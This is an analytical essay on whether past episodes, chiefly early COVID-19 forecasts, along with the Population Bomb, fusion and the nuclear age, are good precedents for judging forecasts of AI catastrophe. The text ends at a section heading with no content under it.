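# What COVID-19, the population bomb, fusion and nuclear history show about AI risk forecasts

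## The dispute and the ideas needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has never caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check forecasts of one against earlier cases. People who argue about the risk therefore rely on precedents, which are past episodes they cite as evidence about how AI will go. Both sides often cite four: the early spread of COVID-19, the famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968), the long wait for fusion power, and the nuclear age. One side sees exponential growth and ignored warnings in them, while the other sees failed predictions of doom and counteracting forces that the forecasters left out.

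A single COVID-19 forecast is enough to start the dispute. In early 2020 the firm Good Judgment asked its superforecasters, amateurs it pays because they have been unusually accurate over years of testing, how many cases the World Health Organization (WHO) would have reported by 20 March. On 20 February they put the chance of a total above 200,000 at 3%. The WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 19 March gave a total of 209,839.

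*New blog*, a notice from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk, said that 3% is about as low as anyone goes short of certainty, that the panel saw no reason to revise it two weeks later, and that the number "should humble us all". Law (2020) reached the opposite verdict that June in the TIME article *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, which listed among the same panel's successes its early February prediction of between 100,000 and 200,000 cases by 20 March. The world reached 200,000 on 19 March.

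Both accounts have their facts right. Law looks at how near the forecast range came to the actual total and gives no probability, while the Winton Centre looks only at the probability. The Winton Centre's reading is better for scoring the forecast. The public version of the question, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), offered five ranges, and the correct answer was "More than 200,000", so a forecast of the range below was wrong however close the boundary lay. The total was not very close to the boundary either, as the next WHO report put it at 234,073. The panel had also grown more confident in the meantime. According to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a consultancy's note to clients, the panel's probability for the 100,000 to 200,000 range peaked at 96% in early March and was still 86% on 13 March.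 However, a single miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, because about three in every hundred events that a good forecaster rates at 3% should happen.

The Slate Star Codex post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) accepts that forecasts missed the pandemic and blames officials and journalists for waiting for proof. It argues that predicting the pandemic in mid-February was hard, but even a 10% chance of one would have justified tough early measures. On that view, how likely a disaster is and whether to act against it are separate questions. This matters for AI because people can differ more than a hundredfold on the probability of disaster and still agree that it is too high.

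### What proponents and skeptics claim

Proponents hold that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe. Skeptics think the risk is very small, far off or badly argued, though many of them expect AI to matter a great deal. Many prominent AI scientists signed the best-known statement of the proponents' case in May 2023. It already refers to two of the precedents, ranking the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Field 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

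The size of the gap is clearest in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024), a study from the spring of 2023. Eleven "concerned" experts and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments. They estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups were small, and the concerned experts were recruited largely through the funder's staff and the effective altruism community, so the figures describe these two groups rather than the profession as a whole.

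Both groups expected powerful AI, putting the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would follow: how soon AI would go far beyond that level, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. Yet one skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports similar resistance to changing views in an earlier, larger tournament, where four months of discussion and a reward for good arguments moved neither specialists nor superforecasters much.

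Many people fit neither camp. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he approached. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The shares total 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public talk about AI into four narratives rather than two (hype, doom, denial and normalcy). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change.

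Forecasts also depend heavily on what sort of AI the forecaster has in mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe before 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

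### Four episodes, two sets of lessons

James Lewis makes the skeptics' historical argument most bluntly in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. He treats fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics. A magazine announced an age of famine in 1964, but obesity came instead. Writers in the early 1970s called four billion people unsustainable, and there are now eight billion. A pundit in 2019 expected the next pandemic to kill tens of millions in a short time, but COVID-19 killed seven million in three years, by Lewis's figure. His one exception is nuclear war, which he considers a real existential threat, and he thinks the lingering fear of it became the model for fears of imaginary threats. People who warn about AI risk draw on much of the same history.

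| Episode | Lesson proponents draw | Lesson skeptics draw |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, early 2020 | Growth looks harmless until late, and respectable opinion dismisses those who extrapolate it | The worst forecasts overshot, because people changed their behaviour |
| *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | The growth was real, and the warning may have helped prompt the remedy | Famine did not follow from growth, because food supply grew too |
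| Fusion power, 1950s onward | A late technology can still arrive | Knowing the physics does not tell anyone the date |
| The nuclear age, 1930s onward | A few physicists foresaw a world-changing weapon while eminent colleagues scoffed | Predicted nuclear wars did not come, and the danger came from weapons that demonstrably worked |

Lewis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, which weakens his list as it would any such list, including a proponent's. Deciding what can be learned from an episode requires some ideas about how forecasts work.

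### Growth, and what early growth cannot reveal

A quantity grows exponentially when it takes the same time to double however large it already is. If N0 is the starting number and d the doubling time, the number after time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

If 1,000 cases double every five days, there are 2,000 after five days, 4,000 after ten and 64,000 after thirty. The last five days add 32,000 cases, as many as had accumulated until then. The WHO's count of COVID-19 cases grew in a similar way. The first 100,000 cases took over three months, and the next 100,000 took twelve days. If cases had kept doubling every twelve days, the next twelve days would have added 200,000.

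No quantity grows exponentially forever. A virus runs out of people to infect, and a market runs out of buyers. The simplest description of growth with a limit is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential, is steepest halfway up, and flattens as it nears a ceiling K.

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

Here are the same thousand cases, with the same five-day doubling time at the outset, under three assumptions about the ceiling.

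| Day | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 3,990 | 3,880 |
| 20 | 16,000 | 15,800 | 13,900 |
| 30 | 64,000 | 60,200 | 39,300 |
| 40 | 256,000 | 204,000 | 72,100 |
| 60 | 4,096,000 | 804,000 | 97,600 |

On day 10 the three columns are within 3% of each other, too close for any real case count to distinguish. By day 60 the largest is forty times the smallest. We can therefore estimate the doubling time fairly well from early data but learn almost nothing from it about where the growth will stop. To estimate that, we need other information, such as the size of the population. This is a problem for both sides, because growth that is exponential now may not stay exponential, and even if every exponential becomes an S-curve, the growth may do harm before it flattens.

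Small errors in the doubling time also compound. If the true doubling time is six days and a forecaster uses five, the forecast will be about a quarter too high after ten days and four times the true number after sixty, even if growth has no ceiling.

### Mechanisms, base rates and the choice of comparison

There are broadly two ways to make a forecast. A mechanism-based forecast works out the outcome from its causes. For example, if every infected person infects two others, the outbreak will grow, whatever earlier outbreaks did. The other way is to ask how often similar things have happened. That frequency is the base rate, and the past cases used to calculate it are the reference class. Forecasters also call this method taking the outside view, and it was part of the training in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's research programme on forecasting. *Evidence on good forecasting practices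 from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the project's evidence.

Base rates guard against being carried away by a good story, but a forecaster has to choose which class of past cases to use. In a made-up example, 2 of the last 40 new outbreaks became pandemics, so the base rate is 5%. But if only 5 of the 40 had reached several continents, and both pandemics were among those 5, the base rate for outbreaks that have already reached several continents is 40%. Arithmetic can't settle which class to use, and the narrower one is more relevant but has only five cases.

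This problem is acute in the AI dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, above all humans, has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. These two reference classes support opposite forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with a separate species outright and group AI with electricity and the internet. So people disagree about which track records apply to AI, as well as about whether to trust track records or mechanisms.

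The two groups still differed in temperament. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting. Simple arithmetic supports the skeptics. If a conclusion needs five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 33%. But the conclusion is more likely than this if the steps tend to hold or fail together, or if several routes lead to the same outcome.

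### Growth that provokes a response

The logistic curve has a fixed ceiling, but in human affairs growth is often limited by a counteracting feedback, a response that the growth sets off and that slows or reverses it. Suppose again that each infected person infects two others. If frightened people halve their contacts, each infected person infects one other, and new cases stop increasing. If they cut contacts by 60%, each infects 0.8 on average, and the outbreak shrinks even though the virus has not changed. Michael Jackson, an epidemiological researcher, told Law that the course of the pandemic depended heavily on human behaviour, which could change abruptly and unpredictably.

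Whether a feedback arrives in time depends on how fast it is relative to the growth, and for AI this is still an open question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some respondents expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

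If people respond to a forecast and not just to the growth itself, the forecast can be self-defeating, meaning that it fails to come true because people acted on it. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci publicized an official American projection that there could be a million Ebola cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. The Slate Star Codex post suggests that alarms like hers may be why the epidemic stayed contained. The low count cannot settle this, because it would have been the same if the projection had been a false alarm, a warning of a harm that was never real. Crediting the warning requires separate evidence that people acted because of it and that their actions were strong enough to make the difference. Without that requirement, no prediction of disaster could ever be shown to be wrong. The opposite of a false alarm is a missed warning, a sound warning that nobody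 acts on, and a precaution against either error makes the other more likely.

### Five checks

These ideas suggest five features that a reliable forecast might have. The features still have to be tested against the episodes, and none guarantees success. For example, the superforecasters' question of February 2020 was very specific and had a clear date, but their forecast still failed.

1. Measured driver: had someone measured the quantity that was supposed to produce the outcome, or did the forecaster assume it?
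2. Short horizon: did the forecast reach only a few doubling times ahead?
3. Feedbacks accounted for: did the forecaster model the responses that the growth would provoke, or have good reason to think they would come too slowly to matter?
4. Few unproven steps: did the outcome follow from the driver without further steps that nobody had yet demonstrated?
5. Specific dated claim: did the forecast name an outcome and a date precisely enough that it could turn out wrong?

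## COVID-19: measured growth, then changed behaviour

Proponents cite the month or so in early 2020 when cases outside China doubled roughly every four days while many officials and journalists called the worry overblown. Skeptics point to the period that followed, when people stayed at home, some under orders and many out of fear, and growth stopped while there were still many people left to infect.

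### Three essays and their critics

Within months of the outbreak, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna asked what it implied for a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over years. A slow takeoff should give people time to learn from smaller problems, act on warning signs and agree that something is wrong. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) argued that governments had all of these advantages before COVID-19 and wasted them. They had dealt with SARS, but its lessons did not apply to a virus that people without symptoms could pass on. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, and most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March, people were still calling the virus "just like the flu". Krakovna expects the same with AI, where dismissing the danger will seem more prudent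 than calling for early action, which will look like panic.

This argument is about institutions, so it does not depend on AI growing like a virus. In a later review of the essay, Krakovna noted that Britain delayed locking down against the Alpha variant so as not to "cancel Christmas", although it was known by then that early lockdowns work better. But she also noted that governments generally moved faster against Omicron than they had against the original virus, which gave her some hope that small AI disasters could teach institutions to respond. The analogy is weak on timing, because most governments went from first reports to drastic measures in about two months. That was too slow for this virus, but it would be quick for a danger that took years to build up.

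Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made a bolder claim in his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). He wrote that politicians, journalists and commentators kept treating a global pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend made its timing and scale obvious, and that people who think AI progress is stalling are repeating the mistake. The case counts can settle whether the pandemic was obvious, and from what date.

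The comparison reached its largest audience in February 2026. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020 and told them they were in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. Shumer runs an AI company, and his main evidence is his own experience of describing an app in plain English, leaving the computer for four hours and returning to a finished product. He predicts lost jobs more than catastrophe, and advises readers to save money and spend an hour a day experimenting with AI. Unlike Schrittwieser, he does not base the comparison on a measured curve, and uses the pandemic mainly to remind readers that dismissive people have been wrong before.

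In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accept that AI is transformative but object to the pandemic comparison. They argue that an essay that opens with a pandemic is bound to frighten people, and that frightened people press legislators to restrict a technology that could help them. They add that even in the actual pandemic, panicked behaviour was poorly matched to the threat. These objections concern the comparison's effects and don't address whether it is accurate.

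Coogan argues in *AI Is Not Covid* that COVID-19 cases followed a logistic curve because there are only eight billion people to infect. He accepts that AI is growing exponentially now, but expects its effects on society to come as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. Coogan is right that the curve had to bend, but it first bent before there was a shortage of people to infect. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* reports an estimate that only 3.2% to 4% of the population in eleven European countries had caught the virus by early May 2020, when the epidemic there was already shrinking. This helps the skeptics more than Coogan's own explanation does, because it means growth can stop at a small fraction of its theoretical limit if people react to it.

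### What the case counts showed, and when

On 20 February 2020, the superforecasters gave a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases by the deadline a month later. That morning the WHO had reported 75,748 cases worldwide, only 548 of them new. At that pace the total would reach about 91,000 by the deadline. China had also just tightened its case definition and expected to discard some earlier diagnoses, which would take some cases off the count.

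But nearly 99% of those cases were in China, where the outbreak had levelled off. Cases elsewhere were few but growing fast, and the world total would look flat until they caught up with China's. The counts below show the two separately. They come from five of the WHO's daily reports, beginning with the *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) for 7 February.

| Date | Cases in China | Cases elsewhere | Doubling time elsewhere since the previous row |
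|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 31,211 | 270 | |
| 20 February | 74,675 | 1,073 | 6.5 days |
| 5 March | 80,565 | 14,768 | 3.7 days |
| 12 March | 80,981 | 44,279 | 4.4 days |
| End of 19 March | 81,300 | 152,773 | 4.2 days |

Between 20 February and the end of 19 March, cases outside China grew 142-fold in 28.6 days, doubling every 4.0 days on average. Part of this growth came from wider testing, which found cases that already existed. Death counts depend less on testing, but they grew even faster. The WHO had counted 267 deaths outside China by 5 March and 6,587 two weeks later, a doubling about every three days.

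What could a forecaster have worked out on 20 February? If China's count stays at 74,675 and the 1,073 cases elsewhere double every d days, the total after t days is

T(t) = 74,675 + 1,073 × 2^(t/d)

The answer depends almost entirely on d.

| Doubling time outside China | World total at the end of 19 March |
|---|---|
| 8 days | 87,000 |
| 6.5 days (the trend up to 20 February) | 97,000 |
| 5 days | 131,000 |
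| 4 days | 227,000 |
| 3.5 days | 383,000 |

So a forecaster who separated out China and extrapolated correctly would still have expected fewer than 100,000 cases. For cases to pass 200,000, the doubling time had to fall from 6.5 days to just under 4.2. Schrittwieser's "obvious" is therefore wrong for 20 February, at least if it means obvious from the published counts. Investors hadn't expected this growth either, since share prices had reached a record high eight days earlier, as Slate Star Codex notes.

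Even so, 3% was too low, because the 6.5-day doubling time was based on very limited data. Of the 1,073 cases, 621 were on a single cruise ship off Japan, and spread on a ship is a poor guide to spread in a city. South Korea's count had doubled overnight to 104. Iran had reported its first two cases, and both patients had died. An estimate in the same WHO report put the death rate at 0.94% of people infected. At that rate, two deaths imply around 200 infections some weeks earlier, when Iran had reported none. Two deaths are weak evidence, but like the jump in South Korea, they suggested that the epidemic was larger than the counts. Anyone who thought there was a one in ten chance that the doubling time would fall to four days should have forecast 10%. Italy's confirmed cases rose from three that morning to 41,035 four weeks later.

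The panel's forecast in early March is much harder to defend. By 5 March, cases outside China had been doubling every 3.7 days for two weeks, and continuing that trend gave a world total of about 307,000 at the deadline. The total would stay below 200,000 only if the doubling time lengthened to more than 4.8 days. Yet around then the panel's probability for a total between 100,000 and 200,000 peaked at 96%. Adding 2,241 cases a day, the increase on 5 March, gives about 128,000, inside the panel's range. This does not prove that the forecasters assumed constant daily increases, but Eurasia Group, the consultancy that published their numbers, did. On 13 March it projected about 190,000 cases by repeatedly adding the latest daily increase, while warning that the increase could itself rise. Doubling the WHO's count outside China every 4.4 days, the pace of the previous week, would have given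 226,000. The actual total was 234,073.

Other people also set their expectations too low. On 21 February Good Judgment opened a public question on how many deaths the WHO would report by 1 June. It closed on 15 March, eleven weeks early, with the answer "More than 5,500" (Good Judgment Open, *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus*, 2020). Individual forecasters sometimes anticipated more than the panel did. Shannon Gifford, a superforecaster who works for the city of Denver, told Law that she had raised the virus with colleagues as early as January and they had looked at her blankly.

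Extrapolating from the doubling time was more accurate than the panel in March, but it would have greatly overestimated cases in April. If cases outside China had kept doubling every 4.2 days for another thirty days, they would have passed 20 million by 18 April. The WHO had counted about 2.2 million worldwide by then.

### Why growth surprises people

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to expect roughly straight-line growth when growth is exponential. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans in late March 2020. In the first, participants described the growth of cases as if it followed a straight line. In the other two, the researchers first gave some participants, chosen at random, instructions on how to avoid the error. Those participants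 gave higher estimates of the virus's growth than the rest and were more willing to support social distancing.

The experiments show that the bias is real, that it affects which policies people support and that a short explanation reduces it. They don't show that it misled the superforecasters, who understand exponential growth. The panel may have expected the outbreak to be contained, as SARS had been, which would be a mistake about the reference class. Some people who doubt an exponential trend understand the curve but think something will interrupt it, and in April 2020 they would have been right. Yet proponents often treat everyone who doubts such a trend as a victim of the bias.

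### What experts and the public expected

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) is the fullest record of what specialists thought as the epidemic took off. It reports thirteen weekly surveys of infectious disease modellers, run from 18 February to 11 May 2020. Forty-one modellers took part, with 15 to 22 responding each week. They gave ranges or probabilities instead of single numbers, and McAndrew and Reich averaged these into a combined forecast.

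On Mondays and Tuesdays, the experts estimated how many confirmed cases the United States would have by Sunday. In the first four surveys, their combined forecast was on average 51% too low, or about one doubling behind. The typical expert in the first five surveys did worse than a hypothetical "unskilled forecaster" who spreads the probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers that any expert gave. From the fifth survey on, the average error was only 2.5%. By then the researchers had begun to show participants how their earlier forecasts had turned out, and growth was slowing, which makes any forecast easier.

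The same experts did much better on a far more distant question. In mid-March, when the country had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, they gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The count on 31 December was 336,802. By contrast, a computer model that the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The experts probably did well because the long-range question depends more on mechanism, namely how many people the virus could reach and what share of them it kills. Their range was also enormous. Its low end was 6,000 deaths on 16 March, and its high end was 1.7 million two weeks later.

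McAndrew and Reich report that the combined 90% range for cases contained the true number in all thirteen weeks, and suspect that the ranges were too wide. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) found overconfidence in the survey of 16 and 17 March. The experts' combined 80% range for cases on 29 March ran from 10,500 to 81,500. The true figure was 139,061, which was higher than 15 of the 18 modellers had thought possible. The two findings are compatible, because a combined range can be wide enough when most of the individual ranges are too narrow. People usually hear from one expert at a time, so the second finding matters more for them.

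Recchia and colleagues also ran their own survey in Britain, almost entirely between 7 and 12 April 2020. They surveyed 140 experts, mostly statisticians and mathematical modellers recruited through social media, and 2,086 members of the public. Participants estimated how many people in the country would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020, and gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

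| Group | Median forecast of UK deaths | Share whose 75% range contained the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30,000 | 36% |
| Public, most numerate quarter | 25,000 | 16% |
| Public, everyone | 20,000 | 10% |
| Actual deaths | 75,346 | |

If people judged their own uncertainty well, the right-hand column would show 75% in every row. The experts did better than the public on all four questions in the survey, but that is a weak test of forecasting skill. Only 19 of the 140 experts were epidemiologists, and probably few of the 140 ran a model before answering an informal survey.

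In Germany, the public's misjudgement became clear sooner. Recchia and colleagues cite a mid-March survey in which the median forecast of German deaths for the whole year was passed within 16 days.

Unlike these COVID-19 forecasts, which were too low, forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak tended to be too high. Recchia and colleagues describe a review of published Ebola forecasts in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven forecasts that their makers considered best cases predicted more deaths than occurred. So experts have no consistent bias towards alarm or complacency that a reader could correct for, but their ranges were too narrow in both epidemics.

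Nobody knew what share of infections were being confirmed as cases. In seven surveys, McAndrew and Reich asked the experts to estimate this share for the United States, and the median answers ranged from 6% to 16%. Reconstructions from 2021 suggest that infection estimates for early March 2020 were a hundred to a thousand times too low, although the reconstructions themselves disagree widely. COVID-19 therefore only partly passes the first of the five checks, a measured driver, because the growth rate was measured reasonably well but the size of the epidemic was not.

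### How caution bends an epidemic curve

Epidemiologists track the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. At the start of an epidemic, when nobody is immune and everyone behaves normally, R is called R0. It then falls as people become immune and change their behaviour.

R = R0 × c × s

Here c is the share of normal contacts that people still have, and s is the share of the population that can still catch the disease. Growth stops when R falls to 1. If R0 is 2.4, this happens when c × s falls to 1/2.4, or about 42%. It can fall that far because 58% of people have become immune, because people have cut their contacts by 58%, or because of a combination of the two.

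The first route is Coogan's logistic curve, whose ceiling depends on the size of the population. The second, changed behaviour, can work at any point. Suppose that people cut their contacts in response to the number of daily deaths, D, and halve them when deaths reach some level D0. A simple formula for the fraction of contacts that remain is c = 1/(1 + D/D0). While hardly anyone is immune, R falls to 1 when D reaches (R0 − 1) × D0, which is 1.4 times D0 for an R0 of 2.4. Above that level the epidemic shrinks, people relax, and it grows again. Joshua Weitz and colleagues studied models of this kind in 2020 and found that they produce plateaus and repeated waves instead of the standard model's single large peak.

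This simple model shows why early data were such a poor guide to the eventual toll. If the virus is more infectious, with an R0 of 3, the level at which growth stops rises from 1.4 to 2 times D0. If people tolerate twice as many deaths before they react, that level doubles. A forecaster could estimate R0 in February from the first clusters of cases, but could not look up D0, because it depends on how many deaths a society will tolerate before people change their lives, which differs between countries and changes over time.

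The feedback was also late, because people who die of COVID-19 usually do so about three weeks after catching it. If infections double every four days, they grow almost fortyfold in that time. People who changed their habits in response to the latest deaths were therefore reacting to the level of infection about three weeks earlier.

### The 510,000 deaths that Imperial College calculated

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published the most influential document of the pandemic's first months, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. It estimated the effects of the virus in Britain and the United States under various policies. A review by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions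 NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), gives the report's projections for an R0 of 2.4 and no control measures: 81% of people would catch the virus, about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, and deaths would peak after about three months.

The calculation is easy to follow in outline. In the simplest model of an epidemic, where everyone mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

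z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

For an R0 of 2.4, this gives 88% of the population infected. Ferguson's team used a more detailed model and got 81%, or about 53 million people in Great Britain. If 510,000 of them die, the virus kills just under 1% of the people it infects.

These totals assumed no control measures and no spontaneous changes in behaviour. Report 9 itself called that unlikely, and it did not happen. The totals are therefore not failed predictions, though people who think the danger was exaggerated often quote them that way. Most of the report compares policies. For a slightly higher R0 of 2.6, it projected 550,000 British deaths with no action and between 12,000 and 120,000 under various suppression policies. A critic who picked one of the lower figures could call the report too optimistic.

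Some of the model's assumptions can be checked separately. The fatality rate held up against the later estimate of 1.2% that Recchia and colleagues used for Britain, although that estimate also came from Imperial College. The team deliberately made the false assumption that behaviour would stay the same, so that they could measure how dangerous the virus was if left alone. The resulting figure of 510,000 deaths was therefore useful for deciding whether to act but not as a forecast, because people would have grown cautious whatever the government did.

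The same assumption creates a problem for the later claims of success. In June 2020 Imperial College London announced that measures such as lockdowns and school closures had averted about 3.1 million deaths in the eleven European countries, and that the reproduction number had dropped by 82% on average. The team got the 3.1 million by comparing actual deaths with those its model predicted without any measures. If fear alone would have kept many people at home, some of those deaths would have been averted without the measures, and the estimate of what the measures achieved is too high.

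### Fear or orders?

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found a way to separate the effect of stay-at-home orders from the effect of people's own caution. They used mobile phone records of visits to more than two million American businesses. Some local labour markets straddle a state or county border, and for a while one side was under a stay-at-home order and the other was not. People on both sides read the same news and faced much the same risk of infection, so any difference in visits was probably due to the order.

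Visits fell by about 60 percentage points, and the orders accounted for only 7 of those points. People had started staying away before the orders, and they stayed away more where their county had reported more deaths, much as the model with D0 assumes. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly.

The study counts visits to businesses, not infections, and a crowded bar spreads more disease than a quiet hardware shop. It also can't detect the effect of anything that reached both sides of a border at once, such as a national declaration of emergency or widespread alarm at a neighbouring county's order. It covers one country in one spring. Still, the ratio of 7 to 60 is lopsided enough that voluntary caution must have caused much of the fall in visits in the United States.

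The skeptics' strongest argument from COVID-19 in the AI dispute is that millions of people responded to the danger without waiting for institutions to perform well. Krakovna's poor assessment of governments therefore does not settle how well a society copes. But people could see the deaths, and they could reduce their own risk by staying at home. They would not respond in the same way to a danger that gave no visible warning or that they could not avoid individually.

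### How far ahead forecasts worked

With some reservations, forecasts did better over short periods and when they took the policy as given, as we would expect if behaviour was the hardest thing to predict. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2022), Estee Cramer and colleagues scored the forecasts that dozens of research teams had submitted to a shared archive. Errors were three to five times larger twenty weeks ahead than one week ahead. Combining all the teams' models gave the most consistently accurate forecasts, as combining predictions had for McAndrew and Reich's experts.

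The experts also made some forecasts conditional on policy. On 4 May they estimated that Texas would have about 1,360 new cases a day in mid-June if it kept loosening restrictions and 825 if it didn't. Texas reopened its shops, and the forecast that assumed loosening was 23% off, while the other was 54% off. Forecasts for Georgia and Washington State showed the same pattern. There were only three cases, and somebody had to decide afterwards which scenario each state had followed, but the results suggest that much of the error in ordinary forecasts came from not knowing what people and governments would do.

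Human judgement seems to have helped most in predicting outcomes that depended heavily on behaviour. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two COVID-19 studies, one of Germany and Poland and the other of Britain, that compared people's short-term forecasts with those of models. People were better than the models at predicting cases but worse at predicting deaths. A likely reason is that next week's deaths mostly result from infections that have already happened, so changes in behaviour affect them less.

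### Did forecasting fail?

John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, was the best-known scientific skeptic of early 2020. On 17 March he calculated in the health publication STAT that the virus would kill about 10,000 Americans if 1% of the population caught it and 0.3% of those died. He offered this as an illustration, while arguing that the data were too poor to justify long lockdowns. The United States passed 10,000 deaths in early April.

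Later that year Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner published *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. They blamed the failure on poor data, wrong assumptions, results that changed greatly with small changes in the inputs, groupthink and selective reporting. They wanted forecasters to publish full ranges of outcomes, check them continually against events and count the harms of lockdowns as carefully as those of the virus. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*. A quantity is fat-tailed if rare extreme cases account for much of the total, as with pandemic deaths. They argued that a single best guess of such a quantity is almost useless to a decision-maker, and that its later success or failure is weak evidence of whether precautions were wise. In their view, decisions should depend on how bad the worst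 plausible outcomes are and whether early action can prevent them cheaply.

The two sides agree that single-number forecasts were a poor guide, but disagree about who has to prove their case. Ioannidis and his co-authors think a very damaging measure needs a forecast good enough to support it. Taleb and his co-authors think that when a threat multiplies, waiting for a good forecast is the most dangerous choice. The doubling times favour Taleb's side for March 2020, because cases outside China were more than tripling every week. They offer much less support for measures that lasted many months, by which time better data existed and the damage had mounted.

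The early numbers themselves mostly erred in one direction.

| Date in 2020 | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 2.2 million US deaths if nobody reacts (Ferguson and colleagues) | People reacted; about 1.2 million reported deaths over several years |
| 17 March | About 10,000 US deaths if 1% of people are infected (Ioannidis) | Passed in early April |
| Late March | 81,000 US deaths, outbreak over by August (model used by the federal government) | 336,802 deaths by the end of the year |
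| March to May | 150,000 to just over 250,000 US deaths by the end of the year (McAndrew and Reich's experts) | 336,802 |
| April | 30,000 UK deaths by the end of the year (Recchia and colleagues' experts) | 75,346 |

Every forecast here of what would actually happen was too low. The only figure that was too high came from Imperial College's Report 9, which estimated what would happen if nobody reacted. American deaths eventually exceeded half that figure, despite distancing and vaccines. Those who compared the virus to flu were further off, since American deaths in 2020 alone were about nine times those of an average flu year. So the skeptics' lesson that the worst forecasts overshot is true of simple exponential extrapolation and of Report 9's no-action scenario, but it poorly describes what experts predicted.

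Countries have reported about seven million COVID-19 deaths worldwide, a figure James Lewis used to argue that talk of tens of millions was overblown. But many countries missed most of their COVID-19 deaths. The WHO estimated that there were 14.9 million excess deaths, or deaths above the normal number for the period, in 2020 and 2021 alone. That is still short of tens of millions, but much closer than Lewis's comparison suggests.

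### The pandemic that did not come

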